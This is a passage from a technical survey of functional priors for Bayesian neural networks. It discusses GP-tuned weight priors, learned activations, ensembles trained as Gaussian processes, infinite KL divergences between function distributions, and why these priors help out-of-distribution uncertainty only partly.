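| Fixed Gaussian prior | 74.7% (0.748) | 81.5% (0.581) | 85.3% (0.498) |
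| Fixed Gaussian prior, tempered | 74.1% (0.756) | 82.3% (0.540) | 87.7% (0.396) |
| Tuned Gaussian prior | 75.2% (0.736) | 83.3% (0.518) | 86.9% (0.429) |
| Fixed hierarchical prior | 75.2% (0.721) | 86.0% (0.435) | 87.3% (0.409) |
| Tuned hierarchical prior | 76.5% (0.695) | 87.0% (0.413) | 88.2% (0.381) |

The tuned hierarchical prior was best throughout, and it beat the ensemble on corrupted images at every severity for the residual network. But the GP doesn't account for all of the improvement. Replacing the fixed Gaussian prior with the fixed hierarchical one, which involves no GP, raised accuracy by 0.6, 4.6 and 1.9 points. Tuning the hierarchical prior to match the GP added about another point in each network. The comparison with the ensemble is also uneven, because the Bayesian methods averaged 200 samples and the ensemble only five networks.

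A deep ensemble can also use a tuned prior. The prior variance for each layer determines that layer's weight decay coefficient, and Tran and colleagues report that their priors help ordinary MAP training too. But the members would still be MAP estimates in weight space.

### Learning the activation function

In a wide network with one hidden layer, the activation function $\rho$ largely determines the NNGP kernel, and adjusting only the variances keeps the kernel within the family that $\rho$ allows. For example, the activation $\sqrt{2}\cos(ux + b)$, with $u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and a uniformly random phase $b$, gives exactly the kernel $\exp(-\frac{1}{2}|x-x'|^2)$. A ReLU network without biases cannot produce this kernel at any variance, because its output variance grows with the size of the input.

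Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, therefore learn the activation together with the variances. They represent it by a flexible formula or a tiny network of five neurons. Because the functions of a wide network are nearly Gaussian, they can replace the auxiliary network $\phi$ with a formula. For two Gaussians with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is

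$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\,\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right).$$

The means and covariances were estimated from 512 sampled functions. Learning the activation alone did not match the target GP well, but learning it together with the variances gave a better match than learning the variances alone.

On the regression problem of Tran and colleagues, the learned activation came closer to the GP prior than the three tuned weight priors did, with a 1-Wasserstein distance of 7.0 compared with 7.5 to 8.1. After conditioning on the data, however, its posterior was further from the GP posterior, at 10.8 compared with 5.6 to 6.8, and it was worse on every other measure of the posterior in the appendix. Sendera and colleagues nevertheless write that their method matches or outperforms the earlier one on posteriors as well. If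 the prior and the sampler were both exact, the posterior would be right too. So either the remaining error in the prior has a large effect on the posterior, or the sampler missed part of the posterior.

In a second experiment, they classified two-dimensional points and compared their method with an activation other researchers had derived by hand for the same kernel. The learned activation's mean predictions were closer to the GP's, with an average error of 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the better-scaled version of the hand-derived activation.

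### An ensemble as a Gaussian process

Both of these methods impose a functional prior before sampling a single network's posterior. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior*, apply one to the ensemble itself. If the members compute $g_1, \dots, g_M$ and $m(x)$ is their average, they define a GP with mean $m$ and covariance

$$k(x, x') = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \left(g_i(x) - m(x)\right)\left(g_i(x') - m(x')\right),$$

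plus a small constant $\lambda$ when $x = x'$. They then train all members together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{f \sim q}\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid f)\right] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q \,\|\, p\right) - \beta \sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2,$$

where $q$ is the GP defined by the ensemble and $p$ is a GP prior. The method is called functional variational inference, because it fits a tractable distribution over functions to the posterior. In practice, the KL divergence compares $q$ and $p$ only at a batch of inputs.

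The one-weight example shows how the objective works. Let the prior on the output at $x = 1$ be $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and observe $y = 1$ with noise variance 0.25. If the members have mean $m$ and variance $v$ there, the objective with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ is, apart from constants,

$$-2\left[(m-1)^2 + v\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[m^2 + v - \ln v\right].$$

The objective is largest at $m = 0.8$ and $v = 0.2$, the mean and variance of the exact posterior. Two members that predict 0.35 and 1.25 are enough to match these values approximately. The term $\ln v$ pushes members apart, as repulsion does, and the prior determines how far they spread. At an input with no data, they spread until their variance equals the prior variance.

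Deng and colleagues take their prior from ten randomly initialised networks, which they use to estimate the NNGP kernel. The prior is therefore over functions, but the architecture and Gaussian weights still determine it.

On a one-dimensional problem with 50 networks, the method closely resembled the exact NNGP posterior, while ordinary ensembles were overconfident. The table gives the method's 2022 accuracies on CIFAR-100 for residual networks with 20 and 56 layers.

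| Ensemble | 20 layers | 56 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 74.1% | 76.5% |
| Anchored | 75.1% | 76.8% |
| Weight decay | 76.8% | 79.2% |
| Trained as a GP | 76.6% | 79.5% |

The GP ensemble was thus about as accurate as an ordinary ensemble with weight decay, but it gave better uncertainty estimates. On a mixture of CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, it made fewer errors among predictions below an uncertainty threshold. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it had better calibration error and log score at similar accuracy. It also earned more reward than the other ensembles on two decision problems that require exploration.

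Three details complicate the Bayesian interpretation. Without the weight penalty, the weights of the 20-layer network grew large and its accuracy fell, so the functional prior could not regularise the network by itself. The image experiments also compared functions only at training images, so the prior affected unfamiliar images only indirectly. Finally, Deng and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$ for images. In the one-weight example, this value would give $m = 0.98$ and $v = 0.024$, about an eighth of the correct variance. A small $\alpha$ overcounts the data as a cold posterior does, and the image classifiers also had a trainable temperature in their likelihood.

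### Infinite divergences between functions

A more fundamental difficulty with functional variational inference is that the KL divergence between distributions over functions is often infinite, so the objective is not well defined. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this, citing *Understanding variational inference in function-space* by Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020).

Even two almost identical GPs can have an infinite divergence. Take one with kernel $k$ and another with kernel $1.1\,k$, so that its functions are about 5% larger. At any $n$ distinct inputs where the kernel matrix is invertible, the divergence of the second from the first is

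$$\frac{n}{2}\left(1.1 - 1 - \ln 1.1\right) \approx 0.0023\,n.$$

The divergence is 0.23 for 100 inputs and 23 for 10,000. The divergence between the full distributions is the supremum over all finite sets of inputs, so it is infinite. This happens because infinitely many function values determine the scale exactly, and it does not mean that the functions look very different.

The problem is worse for neural networks, because the divergence is infinite even at a finite number of inputs. At more than $d$ inputs, a network with $d$ weights can produce only a $d$-dimensional surface of output values, and a GP with an invertible kernel matrix gives that surface probability zero. The ensemble GP would have the same problem at only $M$ inputs without the constant $\lambda$, because the covariance of $M$ members has rank at most $M - 1$.

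Practical methods stay finite because they use small batches and add such constants, but the strength of the prior then depends on how many inputs the modeller compares and where they lie. The choice of inputs may look like a computational detail, but it becomes part of the model, as the choice of repulsion points does.

One fix is to replace the KL divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which doesn't require a ratio of densities. For the two GPs above, with a prior variance of 1 at every input, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance over $n$ inputs is $(\sqrt{1.1} - 1)^2\,n \approx 0.0024\,n$, so dividing it by $n$ gives about 0.0024 however many inputs there are. Sendera and colleagues report it in this normalised form. When Tran and colleagues tuned the weight prior with a KL divergence, the match improved for the first few iterations and then got worse, whereas with the Wasserstein distance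 it kept improving.

Another way to avoid infinite values is to define the prior and the approximate posterior as distributions over the weights of the same network. The divergence between the resulting distributions over functions then can't exceed the divergence between the weight distributions, which is finite for two ordinary Gaussians. Tuned weight priors have this property because the GP serves only as a target during tuning, and inference then uses a normal density over weights. The drawback is that the result is a posterior under the tuned weight prior, not under the GP.

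Another option is to add independent noise to the outputs of both distributions, which hides the fine detail that makes the divergence infinite. The noise variance has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, because noise of fixed variance would average out over a dense enough set of inputs. The modeller has to choose the amount of noise, which determines how much detail affects the divergence.

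### Why exact inference can miss unfamiliar inputs

D'Angelo and Henning argued in 2021 that OOD detection needs a suitable prior over functions. A better sampler or divergence does not guarantee high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Two simple models fitted to the same single label at $x = 1$, with noise variance 0.25, show why. One is a straight line through the origin with a slope drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and the other is a GP with the kernel $\exp(-\frac{1}{2}|x - x'|^2)$. The table gives the exact posterior variances.

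| New input | Line through the origin | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the training input) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 0.99 |

The line model is more certain at 0.5 than at the input it has seen, and equally certain at $-1$ and $1$. This is correct given its prior, because anyone who believes the function is a line through the origin should be certain of its value at zero. Its uncertainty is a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs because the prior assigns low uncertainty to many of them.

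ReLU networks without biases share part of this behaviour. For any weights, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Halving every pixel value in an image therefore reduces the variance of the outputs across networks to a quarter. This is true for a deep ensemble, an anchored ensemble and exact samples from HMC, because every function in the model scales this way. Bias terms weaken the effect but do not by themselves make the uncertainty depend on distance from the data.

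The example supports D'Angelo and Henning's claim that the prior matters, but it doesn't show that a GP with a distance-based kernel is the right remedy, which depends on what "distance" means for the data.

### Whether a kernel states beliefs better than an architecture

A kernel's parameters are easier to interpret than the variances of a network's weights, because its amplitude and lengthscale describe how large the functions are and how quickly they change. For tabular data with $D$ inputs, Tran and colleagues use the kernel $\alpha^2 \exp(-|x-x'|^2/l^2)$ and centre the lengthscale $l$ on $\sqrt{2D}$. If the inputs have unit variance, the function values at two typical examples then have a correlation of $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, which is a reasonable way to express moderate smoothness. The tuned priors gave better predictions than deep ensembles on most of the regression datasets.

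The same kernel gives odd results on images. On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues centred the lengthscale on 512 and the variance on 8. An image has 3,072 pixel values. If these have unit variance, the squared distance between two unrelated images averages 6,144, so their outputs have a correlation of $\exp(-6144/512^2) = 0.98$. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the correlation would be even higher. A function drawn from this prior therefore gives nearly the same class scores to every image, much the same fault that Wenzel and colleagues found in Gaussian priors over weights.

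On MNIST, Tran and colleagues show that random functions from their target GP give the ten classes fairly even probabilities. The small amplitude of 1 can explain this. With a lengthscale of 256 and 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, the function values at any two images have a correlation of at least 0.98, so a random function hardly distinguishes between digits. The improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore more likely to come from tuning each layer to a more suitable scale than from better beliefs about images.

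A shorter lengthscale makes the functions vary more, but it does not make pixel distance a good guide to what is unfamiliar. If all pairs of photographs were the same squared distance $2R^2$ apart, a blank image equal to their average would be at squared distance only $R^2$ from each. With 50,000 noise-free training images and $l^2 = 2R^2$, the posterior variance would be 0.63 at a new photograph but about 0.00003 at the blank image, so the GP would be almost certain about an image with no content. Real photographs are not equally far apart, but low-contrast images are unusually close to the average.

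Architectures encode knowledge that this kernel lacks, for instance that an object remains the same when it moves across the picture. In the 2016 experiment that Wilson and Izmailov cite, a kernel classifier that compared raw pixels reached 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Tran and colleagues' table, accuracy with the tuned hierarchical prior ranged from 76.5% to 88.2% across networks, so changing the architecture mattered more than changing the prior within any one network. Deng and colleagues found that the architecture used to build a functional prior also matters. Their 110-layer ensemble was 95.5% accurate with a prior kernel from a 20-layer network and 94.9% accurate with one from a 110-layer network.

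Tran and colleagues call their choice of GP priors "essentially heuristic" and say that no theory shows these priors are better than others. They suggest that priors designed for particular data or architectures might be preferable in some applications. A modeller who knows that a signal is smooth, or how large it can be, can express that knowledge as a kernel. It is harder to write a kernel for photographs that makes two pictures of a cat similar and a blank image very different from both, and researchers usually train neural networks to learn that kind of similarity.
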